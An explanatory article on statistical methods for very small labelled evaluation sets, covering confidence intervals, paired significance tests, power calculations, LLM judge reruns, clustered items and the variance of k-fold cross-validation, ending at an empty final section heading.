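# Cross-validation and significance testing on very small annotated evaluation datasets

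## Comparing evaluators on a few dozen labelled items

Significance testing and cross-validation both use a limited sample to judge how something will perform on other cases. A significance test checks whether luck alone could easily have produced an observed difference. Researchers use cross-validation when they have too few examples to set some aside for testing, so each example serves in turn for building a system and for testing it. Both methods are awkward to use on a few dozen items. Samples that small are now common in artificial intelligence research, but Arawjo (2026) points out in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the field's statistical advice mostly assumes large benchmarks.

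Researchers use the small samples considered here to test evaluators against human judgment. An evaluator is anything that scores or classifies outputs. It may be a metric, which computes a number by formula, such as the share of words that a translation has in common with a reference translation; a classifier, which sorts texts into categories such as polite and rude; or, increasingly, a language model with instructions to grade, called an LLM judge. Researchers ask people to label some cases by hand. Each labelled case is an item, and the human judgment treated as correct is its gold label. An evaluator's accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the gold label.

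### Why the labelled sets stay small

Gold labels are expensive when only experts can supply them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At that rate of roughly $3,900 a contract, 40 contracts would cost more than $150,000. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, three legal experts graded every response in a pilot sample just to choose a language model as the judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) names safety assessment and mental health as other fields where expert ratings remain the standard.

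Researchers check evaluators on as many labelled items as they can afford. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared three LLM raters with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-level mathematics questions. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning research, checks its automated judges on a separate set of attempts to replicate five papers.

Sets that test AI models directly can be smaller still, and the same arithmetic applies to them. One paper of the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has 15 problems. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a biological hypothesis.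 It has 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. Unpublished results are valuable because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but they are also hard to collect. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* uses a larger set of 100 tasks.

### What a score on 30 items estimates

Suppose an evaluator matches the gold label on 21 of 30 items, or 70%. We usually want to know how often it will be right on new cases of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" and estimates the average score over that population. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the score on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and the score on the wider population generalized accuracy. The 70% is the evaluator's exact benchmark accuracy but only an estimate of its generalized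 accuracy.

How far off the estimate is likely to be follows from a short calculation. Write *p* for the evaluator's true accuracy on the population, and score each item 1 if the evaluator is right and 0 if it is wrong. One score has mean *p*. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the square of the score also has mean *p*, so the variance of one score is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add, which gives the total over *n* items a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that total divided by *n*, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*². What remains is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is its square root:

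$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy *p* is unknown, so researchers substitute the observed accuracy. For an observed accuracy of 0.7 on 30 items, the standard error is √(0.21/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an evaluator that scores 70% on 30 items, that is about 16 points either way, from 54% to 86%. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly drew sets of 30 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true accuracy. On very small sets the textbook interval falls short of that rate, and better ones exist. An evaluator with this score might therefore be barely better than a coin toss on yes-or-no labels, or it might be quite good.

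The table repeats the calculation for several set sizes, assuming 70% observed accuracy and one right-or-wrong score per item. Bio-Probe's scoring uses probabilities, so its row is only a rough guide.

| Set | Items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | Worth of one item (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AIME paper | 15 | 11.8 | ±23 | 6.7 |
| Results in Bio-Probe | 21 | 10.0 | ±20 | 4.8 |
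| The example above | 30 | 8.4 | ±16 | 3.3 |
| Questions in *Justified or Just Convincing?* | 40 | 7.2 | ±14 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's wet-lab tasks | 100 | 4.6 | ±9 | 1.0 |

Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

### Two evaluators on the same items

Usually the person with the labelled set wants to choose between evaluators. Take 40 items on which evaluator A is right 30 times (75%) and evaluator B 26 times (65%). Sorting the items by who got them right gives a two-by-two table:

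| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 26 | 14 | 40 |

A leads B by 10 points on the same 40 items. Some of these items were hard, including six that both evaluators got wrong. The standard errors are 6.8 points for A and 7.5 for B. Adding their squares and taking the root gives a standard error of 10.2 points for the difference, and an interval from −10 to +30, but this calculation suits evaluators tested on two separate sets of items.

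A paired comparison uses the fact that both evaluators scored the same items. For each item, subtract B's score from A's. The result is +1 on the 8 items that only A gets right, −1 on the 4 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 28. The average difference is still 10 points, but its standard error, computed from the 40 differences, is 8.6 points, and the interval narrows to about −7 to +27. Miller recommends the paired version wherever practicable and calls the gain "free", since it needs no extra labels. The gain grows with the correlation between the two evaluators' scores. Here the correlation is only about 0.3, so the gain is modest and zero is still well inside the interval.

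The same table yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no true difference. Only the 12 discordant items, which one evaluator gets right and the other gets wrong, help show which evaluator is better. If A and B were equally good, each discordant item would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses split 8–4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 39% of the time, so p = 0.39, far above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. With 12 discordant items, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is 10–2 or wider.

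A test's false-positive rate is how often it detects a difference when there is none, and its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. The 10–2 rule has a false-positive rate of 3.9%, a little under the nominal 5%, because counts are whole numbers and the next split, 9–3, would exceed 5%. A test can have a low false-positive rate and very little power, in which case a large p-value is nearly uninformative. The results on the 40 items are compatible with A being 27 points better than B, and also with B being 7 points better than A.

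### Fixed and fitted evaluators

All of this assumes that A and B are fixed evaluators, meaning that neither was developed using any of the 40 items. Examples are a published metric with a published pass mark and an LLM judge whose prompt the developer finished before looking at the items. A fixed evaluator doesn't need cross-validation, because every item is already a fair test. Splitting the 40 items into equal parts, scoring A on each and averaging the scores would give 75% again.

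A fitted evaluator is one whose threshold, weights, prompt or examples someone chose using the labelled items. Fitting can improve an evaluator's agreement with human assessors. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used computer programs to grade how relevant documents were to a search topic. Giving the system 16 human labels per topic raised its agreement with human assessors by 0.096 to 0.166, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The paper suggests this is probably because written guidelines don't specify exactly where assessors separate one grade from the next, and a few labels show this.

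Labels used in this way can no longer serve as a test. A threshold chosen to do well on 40 items partly fits the quirks of those items, so its accuracy on them will on average be higher than its accuracy on new ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists independence between the evaluation data and the model among the conditions for reading a benchmark score as an estimate of performance on new cases. Arawjo observes that most systems for building LLM judges do not separate the data for aligning a judge with human opinion from the data for validating it.

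Choosing the best-scoring evaluator is a mild form of fitting, and it is easier to overlook than stronger forms. The pilot for *PLawBench* compared three candidate judges with the human experts and kept the one that agreed best. The measured agreement of a judge chosen this way tends to be too high. If three fixed evaluators each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of the three would score about 76% on average on 40 items. Real evaluators tend to find the same items hard, so the excess would be smaller, but the top score would probably still be partly luck. In Arawjo's example, a developer chooses among 8 models and 5 prompts using 30 items, so any of 40 combinations could come out on top partly by luck.

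One remedy is to fit on half of the labels and test on the other half. With 40 items, this leaves 20 for the test, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points at 70% accuracy. Cross-validation is an attempt to avoid this loss of precision.

### Five-fold cross-validation on 40 items

Suppose now that A is an LLM judge that gives each output a mark from 1 to 10, and that its developer has to choose the mark at which an output counts as acceptable. Five-fold cross-validation goes like this:

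1. Shuffle the 40 items and deal them into five folds of 8.
2. Put the first fold aside. On the other 32 items, find the pass mark that agrees best with the gold labels.
3. Apply that pass mark to the 8 items in the first fold and record the share it gets right.
4. Do the same with each of the other folds in turn, choosing the pass mark afresh every time.
5. Average the five scores.

By the end, each item has been used once to test a version of the evaluator that was fitted without it. The fitting has to start from scratch in each round. If the developer tuned the judge's prompt on all 40 items beforehand and only the pass mark inside the loop, the prompt would already contain information from the test fold, and the average would again be too high.

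Suppose an evaluator gets 7, 6, 4, 7 and 6 items correct out of 8 across five folds. Its scores are 87.5%, 75%, 50%, 87.5% and 75%, with an average of 75%. This spread is about what chance would produce, so it isn't good evidence that the evaluator performs better on some folds than others. One item moves a fold's score by 12.5 points, and the standard error of a 75% accuracy on 8 items is 15.3 points, the same as the standard deviation of these five scores.

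The five scores are not independent, because any two of the fitting sets share 24 of their 32 items, so a standard error that treats them as five separate measurements can be wrong. The 75% is an average over five pass marks rather than the score of a single evaluator, and the pass mark the developer ends up using, after a final fit on all 40 items, may differ from all five.

### Where the variation comes from

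The standard error formula accounts for chance variation in which items were sampled only if the items are independent. Many sets contain related items. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this on real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing roughly eight-ninths of the questions, so the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry the same information, was nearer 1,000 than 10,000. The judge-checking set in *PaperBench* may have the same problem on a smaller scale, because its many yes-or-no grading criteria come from only five papers.

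A fitted evaluator's score also depends on which items are used to fit it. Reshuffling the same 40 items puts different items in each fitting group of 32, which may change the pass mark and therefore the score.

An LLM judge may also give different verdicts when run twice on the same item, just as a model may answer the same question differently. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, notes that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In his worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the answers account for two-thirds of the variance. Running everything twice and averaging cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut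 it by half. Only adding questions reduces the third that comes from the choice of questions.

The last source of uncertainty is the people who did the labelling. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked an LLM judge against 152 human-labelled items and had two people label the same 30 items. Their Cohen's kappa on a yes-or-no distinction was 0.395, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the humans on those items was 0.405 to 0.469. Estimates from 30 items are rough, but these suggest that another labeller would have produced noticeably different gold labels.

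If the labels are yes-or-no, changing two gold labels would erase A's 10-point lead in the running example. Changing the gold label of a discordant item makes the evaluator that was right wrong and the other one right. If this happens to two of the eight items that only A gets right, both evaluators are right on 28 of 40. The paired standard error barely changes, from 8.6 points to 8.8.

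## What calculation shows about power on small sets

The comparison of A and B on 40 items gave p = 0.39, which leaves it largely unclear whether one is better. We can calculate the probability of such an outcome in advance from the number of items, the true gap between the evaluators, and the share of items on which only one of them is right.

### Why only discordant items matter

Let *a* be the probability that only A gets an item right, *b* the probability that only B does, and *c* the probability that both do. A's accuracy is *c* + *a* and B's is *c* + *b*, so the difference is *a* − *b*, and items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect it. If only A gets 8 items right and only B gets 4 right, p = 0.39 whether the set has 40 items or 4,000, although A's lead is 10 percentage points on the smaller set and 0.1 points on the larger.

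Suppose a set contains *m* discordant items, each a fair coin toss if the evaluators are equally good. The most lopsided result possible is that all *m* favour the same evaluator. This happens with probability 0.5 to the power *m* for A and the same for B, so the smallest p-value an exact test can give is

$$p_{\min} = 2 \times 0.5^{m}$$

Five discordant items give 0.0625 at best and six give 0.031. With fewer than six, no result can fall below 0.05, however different the evaluators really are. When some items go the other way, it takes more than six:

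| Discordant items | p-value if all favour one evaluator | Narrowest significant split | Lead on a 40-item set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6–0 | 15 points |
| 9 | 0.004 | 8–1 | 17.5 points |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 10–2 | 20 points |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 12–3 | 22.5 points |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 15–5 | 25 points |

The worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 items. One method wins 8 discordant items and loses 1, which gives p = 0.039. Evaluator A also wins 8 but loses 4, which gives p of about 0.39.

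If 30% of items are discordant, a set of 15 items has a 72% chance of containing fewer than six of them, and a set of 20 has a 42% chance. At 40 items the chance is below 1%. Arawjo's software library, evalstats, prints no statistics for sets of fewer than 15 items. Arawjo based that minimum loosely on simulations, but the discordant-item calculation also supports it.

The minimum of six also limits comparisons with an evaluator that is already good, because A can win an item only where B is wrong. If B is right on 35 of 40 items, A can win at most five, so even a perfect A could not beat B significantly. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, met this limit when testing controllers, programs that decide when to replace a language model's first answer. The first answers to 60 arithmetic problems contained four errors, so even a controller that fixed all four and introduced no new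 ones would have reached only p = 0.125. Sethi advises counting the errors before running such a comparison, and admits not having done so.

### How many items a comparison needs

Each item gets a score of +1, −1 or 0, as in the paired comparison earlier. The average score is the gap, *δ* = *a* − *b*. The squared score is 1 on discordant items and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the discordance rate, *ψ* = *a* + *b*. The variance of one score is therefore *ψ* − *δ*², which equals *ψ* when there is no gap.

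A test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, computed as if the true gap were zero. For the observed gap to clear that line 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors above it, since a normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting *δ* equal to the sum of the two distances and solving for *n* gives

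$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With the running example's discordance rate of 30% and a true gap of 10 points, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539 = 1.526. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 233 items. Detecting a true gap of 20 points takes about 57 items, and a gap of 5 points takes about 940. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula with the same variance in both terms, which gives 228 items for the 10-point gap.

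For a fixed gap, the required number of items rises with the discordance rate. A 10-point gap needs about 155 items if 20% are discordant, and about 76 if 10% are, in which case every discordant item favours A. Only discordant items carry information, but wins for B cancel wins for A, and the pairs that cancel add noise without adding to the gap. Comparing two evaluators therefore takes fewer items, for the same gap, when they fail on mostly the same ones.

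Researchers who use a sample-size calculator meant for independent samples can overestimate or underestimate how many items they need for a paired comparison. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired formula needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than Miller's formula for independent samples. Researchers underestimate the number if they take the per-group figure from a standard tool such as G*Power and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two evaluators. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028, because the per-group figure accounts for the noise in only one evaluator's score, while the difference between the scores contains the noise of both.

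### What 40 items can detect

The same formula can be solved for the power of the running example. With 40 items and 30% discordance, the observed gap has to exceed about 17 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, the observed gap has a standard error of 8.5 points. The threshold is then 0.82 standard errors above the true gap, and the observed gap exceeds it about 21% of the time.

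Even this estimate is too high, because the normal approximation treats the gap as continuous, while the exact test counts whole items and is stricter. The exact test's power is the chance of a significant split at each possible number of discordant items, weighted by the probability of that number and summed. For example, there are twelve discordant items about 14% of the time. Each favours A with probability two-thirds, so A wins ten or more of the twelve, enough for significance, 18% of the time. Summing over all the possibilities gives a power of about 13%, so a researcher with 40 items would miss a real 10-point gap in roughly seven cases out of eight. For a 20-point gap, the approximation gives a power of 65% and the exact test gives 57%.

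Sethi calculated power for the easiest case, in which one system never loses an item to the other. With 60 items, a 10-point improvement would reach significance 56% of the time and a 5-point improvement 8% of the time. Any losses would lower these figures.

Sets of this size can still be adequate when the effects are very large. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents act only on requests that the user has the authority to make. Each comparison used 45 pairs of scenarios to measure how an agent's pass rate changed when the researchers told it who had sent a request and what the user could authorise. They calculated that a comparison with 10 discordant pairs needs a true gap of about 18.5 points to reach 80% power. Yet 136 of their 270 tests were significant, and in 127 of those the observed gap was at least as large as the gap that test could reliably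 detect. Many of the changes exceeded 40 points.

When a comparison has many discordant pairs but a small observed gap, Siu and colleagues also take this as a sign that the true effect is small or absent. That seems too strong, because by their own calculation, a comparison with 20 discordant pairs out of 45 has 80% power only for true gaps of about 27 points or more. A true gap of 15 points could easily produce a small observed one.

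### Why significant results from small sets exaggerate

On 40 items, 12 of them discordant, the narrowest significant split is 10–2, a lead of 20 points. If A's true lead is 10 points, any significant result in A's favour therefore shows a lead at least twice as large. Across all possible numbers of discordant items, the smallest significant lead is 15 points, from a 6–0 split. The significant results show an average lead of about 23 points when the true lead is 10.

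*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) explains that, in online experiments, looking only at results above a threshold selects those in which noise pushed the estimate upwards, so the selected estimates tend to be too large. Gelman and Carlin (2014) called this a type M error, for magnitude. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates inflates the winner's score in much the same way. One partial remedy is to pull every estimate towards zero by an amount learned from earlier experiments. But this can leave the bias in place or make it worse if those experiments are a poor guide, and a team with a single labelled set has no earlier experiments to learn from.

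A significant result can also point the wrong way, which Gelman and Carlin called a type S (sign) error. With 12 discordant items and a true gap of 10 points, only about one significant result in 300 would favour B, the worse evaluator. But if the evaluators are nearly equal, with A alone right on 16% of items and B alone right on 14%, 12 discordant items would give a significant result only 4% of the time, and about a quarter of those results would favour B. The observed lead in any of these significant results would be at least 20 points, ten times the real difference.

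### Running the judge again

Calls to a language model are cheap, so it is tempting to get more data by running an LLM judge several times on each item. As Miller's split of the variance showed, this reduces only the part that comes from the randomness of the answers. To see how much that can help, suppose the judge has its own probability of being right on each item. Its accuracy over *N* items, each run *R* times, has variance

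$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

The between-item part, *σ*<sub>b</sub>², measures how much those probabilities differ from item to item. The within-item part, *μ*<sub>w</sub>, is the average randomness of a single verdict. Reruns, however many, can cut the variance by at most a factor of 1 + *μ*<sub>w</sub>/*σ*<sub>b</sub>².

In Miller's worked example this factor is 3, but measured values are much lower. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under each of two prompts. The median factor was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. On about four problems in five, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little randomness to average out. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the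 most variable one.

If an LLM judge behaved like the median model, unlimited reruns on 40 items would help about as much as adding 14 items. The comparison is loose because the models were writing code at a low randomness setting, and reruns could help more with a judge whose verdicts on borderline cases change from run to run.

Counting every run as a new item is a worse mistake. Five runs on 40 items produce 200 verdicts, but verdicts on the same item tend to agree. At the median correlation Zhou and colleagues measured, 0.74, those 200 verdicts carry about as much information as 50 independent items. When the researchers pooled all the runs, their intervals for performance on new problems were about half as wide as they should have been.

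The number of reruns worth buying depends partly on price. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget of model calls. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and repeating each call three times was 1.6 to 2.4 times more error-prone than a plan that added items first. That plan could draw on 200 items, but a team that needs an expert to label each new item may have none in reserve. Zhou and colleagues derived a rule in which the best number of runs grows with the square root of the ratio of item cost to run cost. By their figures, an item that costs as much as 1,000 runs justifies about 17 runs. Reruns are worth buying at that price, but the ceiling on what they can achieve still applies.

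### Items that come in groups

Repeated verdicts on one item are an extreme case of related data. For different items that are related, like the DROP questions about one passage, the usual correction is the design effect,

$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (k - 1)\,r$$

where *k* is the average number of items in a group and *r* is the correlation between items of the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

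Suppose the 40 items in the running example come from 8 documents, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3 between items from the same document. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 40 items carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The standard error of A's lead rises from 8.6 points to 12.8.

For a paired comparison, *r* is the correlation of the item-by-item differences between the evaluators, not of their scores. A document that is equally hard for both evaluators does not affect the differences. The value of *r* depends on whether A's advantage is concentrated in particular documents.

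Kotawala measured the correlation within subjects on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, by comparing neighbouring models in the top ten. The median correlation was 0.001, but because the subjects averaged 859 questions each, the median design effect was 1.88. One pair's gap came mostly from certain subjects, giving a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. This raised the number of questions needed to resolve that pair from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

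The answer also depends on how the researcher defines a group. Without correction, four of the nine neighbouring pairs had too few questions. Grouping by subject raised the number to six, and other sensible groupings gave between five and nine. Eight documents are too few for a reliable estimate of *r*, so drawing 40 items from 40 documents is much safer than correcting afterwards.

### Power analysis in language research since 2020

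Most of this arithmetic is decades old, but natural language processing made little use of it until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied it to the field's experiments in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They began with GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and fitted regressions to predict the size of a typical improvement and how often two models would agree. They used these predictions to estimate the smallest improvement that each test set could detect with 80% power.

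On the three smallest test sets, the smallest detectable gap was larger than the improvements that researchers were reporting. WNLI, the smallest, has 147 items and could detect only gaps of about 5.3 points or more, while the average reported improvement was 1.7 points. Even test sets of 1,700 to 1,800 items were too small, because the best models were already so accurate that little room for improvement remained. Only about 46% of the past comparisons would have had adequate power.

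Card and colleagues also surveyed 117 comparisons based on human ratings, from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, researchers tested 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. Simulations with variance typical of such data showed that this design was underpowered unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one worked example, a new model improves on the old one by 2 points, and the two agree on 90% of items. With a test set of 500 items, power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is close to 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. This is consistent with the formula given earlier, which gives about 1,960 items for 80% power.

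Later work has found the same problem in newer benchmarks. Kotawala compared five models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. In 11 of the 40 pairwise comparisons, the task had too few questions to detect a gap of the displayed size with 80% power. These 11 included every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5 points.

*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often a small part of a benchmark ranks two models in the same order as the whole. The standard was agreement at least 80% of the time, which is easier to meet than 80% power in a significance test. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, about half of the comparisons between models of similar size were unlikely to meet it. It often took as many as 250 questions to tell apart models with relatively similar scores.

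They also found that ten questions chosen by a method called Anchor Points could order models that differed by more than about 4 points. The method uses earlier results from hundreds of models to find the most informative questions. Someone testing a new evaluator on freshly labelled items has no such results and has to rely on random sampling.

### What the formulas leave open

A sample-size calculation requires the true gap and the discordance rate, and nobody knows either before the comparison. The calculation works well when there are good estimates of both. Card and colleagues estimated them from validation data for SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark on which pairwise gaps and agreement rates were almost the same in the validation and test sets. Of the 19 submissions they expected to have at least 80% power, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test set.

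A 40-item set gives much less precise inputs for a power calculation. The observed discordance of 30% has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 44%. Over that range, the number of items needed to detect a 10-point gap rises from about 120 to 340.

Estimating the gap from the same data is worse. The p-value comes from the same counts as the observed gap, so power computed from that gap adds no further information. A result that just reaches p = 0.05 always has an estimated power of about 50%. Kotawala warns against using such figures as evidence about a comparison already made, as do Card and colleagues. It is more useful to base the calculation on a gap that would change the decision. If a 5-point advantage would justify switching from B to A, detecting it at 30% discordance takes about 940 items.

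The formulas also assume that the items are a random sample of the cases that matter. Siu and colleagues wrote their scenarios by hand, so they limit their conclusions to those scenarios. Many small evaluation sets are similarly built from cases that someone thought of or had on hand. For such a set, a calculated power of 80% applies to a hypothetical population of similar items, which may differ from the cases that come up in use.

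## What theory says about the variance of k-fold cross-validation

The calculations so far apply to fixed evaluators, whose scores on independent items are independent, unlike cross-validated scores. The uncertainty of the LLM judge's 75% score in the five-fold example depends partly on what that score is meant to estimate.

### What a cross-validated score might estimate

A developer about to deploy the judge wants to know how accurate it will be on new cases, using the one pass mark chosen from all 40 items. A researcher comparing ways of building judges wants the method's expected accuracy, which is the average accuracy on new cases over many sets of 40 items, with a pass mark chosen from each set. The 75% could also stand for the average true accuracy of the five versions of the judge tested in the run, each with its own pass mark.

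These three accuracies can differ by a few points. Suppose a pass mark of 7 is right on 78% of new cases and a pass mark of 6 on 72%. If the final fit picks 7, the final evaluator's accuracy is 78%. If three of the five rounds picked 7 and two picked 6, the five versions have an average accuracy of 75.6%. If 70% of all possible 40-item sets lead to 7 and the rest to 6, the expected accuracy of the method is 76.2%.

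Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, asked whether the cross-validated estimate is closer to the error of the final model or to the average error of models fitted to different datasets from the same population. They answered this for least-squares linear regression with squared error and normally distributed noise of constant variance. In this setting, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals (the gaps between the labels and the fitted line), given the inputs. The final model's true error on new cases depends only on the coefficients.

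The cross-validated estimate depends only on the residuals, because adding a linear function of the inputs to all the labels shifts every fitted model by the same function and leaves the held-out errors unchanged. Given the inputs, the estimate is therefore independent of the final model's true error. A dataset that happens to produce a bad model is no more likely to produce a bad cross-validated score than one that produces a good model.

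The estimate is therefore closer, in mean squared error, to the average error over all the labels the same inputs could have had than to the error of the final model. Bates and colleagues combine this with a large-sample result to conclude that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets from the same population. They show the same for a single split into fitting and test data.

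The proof covers only linear regression, whereas a pass mark is fitted to yes-or-no labels. Earlier researchers had noticed, though, that cross-validated scores give little information about the particular model in hand. How much this matters for the judge depends on how far apart the competing pass marks are. In the example above, they are 6 points apart, nearly as much as the standard error of a 75% accuracy on 40 items.

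The 75% is slightly biased even as an estimate of the method's expected accuracy with 40 training items, because each version learned from only 32. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, note that the score is an unbiased estimate of the method's expected performance at the smaller training size.

### The three parts of the variance

Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model fitted without item *i* gets that item right, and 0 otherwise. The cross-validated accuracy is the average of these *n* scores. Its variance is the sum of the covariances of all *n*² ordered pairs of scores, divided by *n*².

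Bengio and Grandvalet show that these covariances take only three values if the items are independent draws from one population and the fitting method ignores their order. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance, *σ*². Two different scores from the same fold have covariance *ω*, which arises because the same version judged both items, so a poor pass mark makes both scores worse. Two scores from different folds have covariance *γ*, because their versions share fitting items and each item helped to fit the version that judged the other.

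With folds of *m* items, there are *n* pairs of the first sort, *n*(*m* − 1) pairs within folds and *n*(*n* − *m*) pairs between folds. These add up to *n*², as they should, and dividing by *n*² gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CV}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

For the judge, *n* = 40, *m* = 8 and *σ*² = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. A single run is not enough to determine the covariances, so suppose that both are 0.002, a correlation of about 1%. The three parts of the variance are then 0.00469, 0.00035 and 0.0016. They sum to 0.00664, which gives a standard error of 8.1 points. The textbook formula uses only the first part and gives 6.8 points. A 1% correlation has this much effect because 1,560 of the 1,600 pairs consist of two different scores.

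Computing the standard error from the spread of the five fold scores doesn't help, because its square is on average less than the true variance by exactly *γ*. In the example, this standard error is again 6.8 points.

The size of the covariances depends on the fitting method. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of regressions with 30 coefficients. On small samples, *γ* contributed a large part of the variance. On large samples, *σ*² dominated because the method returned nearly the same model every time. When they added outliers, *γ* contributed about as much as *σ*² even with 20 observations per coefficient. A single pass mark is much simpler to fit than 30 coefficients, but rewriting a prompt in response to 32 items may be at least as unstable as fitting those regressions.

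### Why one run gives no unbiased estimate

An unbiased estimator of the variance would have to average to the true value over repeated datasets, for every population and every fitting method. The variance of the cross-validated score equals the average of its square minus the square of its mean, *μ*². The square of the observed score, 0.75² = 0.5625, estimates the first term, leaving *μ*² to be estimated.

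For a fixed evaluator, *μ*² is easy to estimate because the scores on two different items are independent, so their product is *μ*² on average. In cross-validation, no two scores are guaranteed to be independent. The product of two scores is on average *μ*² + *ω* if they come from the same fold and *μ*² + *γ* if they come from different folds, where *ω* and *γ* are the covariances. We therefore can't separate *μ*² from the covariances using the scores from a single run.

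Bengio and Grandvalet turn this into a proof:

1. The variance consists of covariances, so an unbiased estimator can use only products of two scores, including the square of each score.
2. By symmetry, only three averages matter: that of the squares, that of the products within folds and that of the products between folds. Their expected values are *σ*² + *μ*², *ω* + *μ*² and *γ* + *μ*².
3. Give these averages the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. To match the variance formula whatever *σ*², *ω* and *γ* are, the weights must be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*.
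4. The *μ*² terms have to cancel, which requires *a* + *b* + *c* = 0. But the weights in step 3 add up to 1.

No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. The same contradiction arises for right-or-wrong scores, where *σ*² = *μ*(1 − *μ*), and for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single item and the within-fold term disappears.

Reshuffling the items into new folds and repeating the procedure doesn't get around the theorem, because every repetition uses the same 40 items rather than a second, independent dataset. The limits that Bengio and Grandvalet prove for the covariances are also wide. They would allow the judge's standard error to be anywhere from 0 to 43 points, though the extremes are implausible.

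The theorem does not rule out useful variance estimates. A biased estimator can be useful if its bias is small or if it reliably overestimates the variance. Some estimators become nearly exact on large samples under extra assumptions about the fitting method. Others use held-out scores from more than one run, as in the nested scheme of Bates and colleagues, which runs cross-validation inside cross-validation. The problem does not arise if *γ* is known to be zero, as it is with independent fitting and test sets.

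### Repeated random splits

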